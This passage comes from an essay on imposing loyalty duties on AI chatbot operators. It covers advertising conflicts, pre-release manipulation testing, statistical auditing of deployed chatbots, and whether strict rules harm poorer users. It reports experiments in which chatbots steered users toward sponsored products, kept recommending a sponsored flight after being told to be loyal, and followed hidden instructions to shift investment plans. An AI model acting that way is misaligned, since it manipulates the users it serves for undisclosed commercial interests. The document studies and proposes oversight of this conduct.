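Lina Khan and David Pozen set out the main objection in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). A company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders. A company that earns its money from advertising gains when users spend more time and money than is good for them, so it can't be loyal to both users and shareholders. Khan and Pozen feared that the fiduciary label would make companies look trustworthy without changing how they earn money, and would distract lawmakers from stronger measures such as breaking companies up or banning some kinds of advertising.

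Balkin replied that the law can put users first, and that directors have to run a company within the law. Professional firms show that this is possible, since the partners of a law firm want profits too. But a law firm's money comes from the client it advises, while a free chatbot's revenue comes from somebody else, which makes the objection hard to dismiss.

A narrower duty might avoid much of the problem by forbidding any payment to influence an answer while allowing labelled advertisements outside it. OpenAI promises roughly this for ChatGPT, but a company can rewrite its promises, as OpenAI did with its rules on health advertising. The book experiment suggests that the line belongs there, because sponsored books sold much better only when the chatbot argued for them. Some conflict would remain, since the operator would still earn more from conversations about things advertisers sell.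 That seems tolerable when people ask about recipes, but perhaps not when they ask about cancer or debt, where a ban on advertising would be safer.

The duty would have to fall on the company. The company couldn't meet it just by telling the model to be loyal, because several models kept recommending the sponsored flight after receiving that instruction. Loyalty also wouldn't make a chatbot competent, so a user harmed by an honest mistake about a drug would still need a negligence claim or some other remedy.

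### What tests before release can and can't detect

A duty of loyalty is hard to enforce if nobody can tell when a chatbot has broken it. Some developers test their models for manipulation before release. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under the framework, a model is supposed to trigger further safeguards if it could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to the point where additional harm on a severe scale would be reasonable to expect.

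Google concluded that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't reached the threshold. Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind that assessment, the experiments with invented funds and supplements. In those experiments, the chatbots changed people's investment plans far more than information cards did. The two findings are compatible because moving imaginary money between invented funds is far from severe harm. They also show how much a model can influence people while staying below the threshold.

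Checking a model's replies before release is easier for a developer than running an experiment with thousands of people. But manipulative language in Gemini's replies was a poor guide to how many people it swayed, so checking replies isn't enough.

Other developers have given the subject less weight. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in 2023, listed persuasion among the dangerous capabilities the company would track. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would address the risk through its usage rules and other policies. A usage rule can forbid operators from manipulating customers, but someone has to find the operators who break it.

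Even a thorough test of a model does not cover the finished product that people use. After release, an operator can add its own system prompt, a list of products that omits the cheaper ones, and a memory of what each user has said over several months. Google's experiments used hidden instructions that the researchers wrote themselves, so the results can show that a model will follow an instruction to steer people, but not which banks or clinics have given it one.

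Someone therefore needs to test chatbots as people use them. Suppose an auditor can run a bank's chatbot with and without the bank's instructions, and it recommends the bank's own fund in 55% of conversations with them and 50% without them. The auditor would need about 1,560 conversations under each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Sending that many people to question human brokers would be very expensive, but software could hold the conversations in a day or so.

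The auditor would need the bank's cooperation, or a legal power to demand it. A rule could require operators to keep dated copies of every version of their chatbots' instructions and product lists, and to hand them over on request. Without those records, an auditor could still compare the bank's chatbot with other companies' chatbots, but any difference might have an innocent explanation. The auditor would also need to test the chatbot with different kinds of customers, because it might favour the bank's fund only when the saver seems wealthy or inexperienced.

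### People who can't afford a professional

Every safeguard has drawbacks, and critics of strict ones usually argue that they hurt poor people. Roberts predicted that New York's original bill would lead companies to remove anything close to legal help. People without a lawyer would suffer most, because they would lose the chatbot and still have no lawyer, while lawyers would face less competition. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Roberts sells AI and the bar association that supported the bill represents lawyers who might gain from it.

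How much a ban would harm people depends on what they would do instead. The Oxford trial gives little reason to think patients would have lost much, since chatbot users did no better than the control group, although newer models may help more. In finance the loss could be large, because the simulations of lifelong saving suggest that most people would do better following a chatbot than carrying on as they are. Nobody has good evidence of this kind for legal advice.

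The access argument is convincing against rules that limit who may give advice, such as New York's first draft and, to some extent, the Illinois law. It is much weaker against rules about honesty and loyalty. A tenant who can't afford a solicitor loses nothing if her chatbot isn't allowed to pretend to be one, and she gains if the letting company can't secretly tell it to discourage her claim.

Loyalty rules that banned all advertising could reduce access, because ads help pay for free use. But ChatGPT shows ads only on its free and cheap plans. If nothing limits what advertisers can buy, the users most exposed to commercial influence will be those least able to pay a professional for a second opinion.

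Advice can also stay cheap while someone is held responsible for it. Garfield charges £2 for a letter, and named solicitors are responsible for its work. Utah allows $4 prescription renewals under a contract that the state can cancel. Both services do one narrow job, which makes them easier to supervise than a chatbot that will discuss anything. Lighter rules for general chatbots might ban sponsored answers, give auditors access and provide a simple way to claim compensation, while leaving people free to ask what they like.
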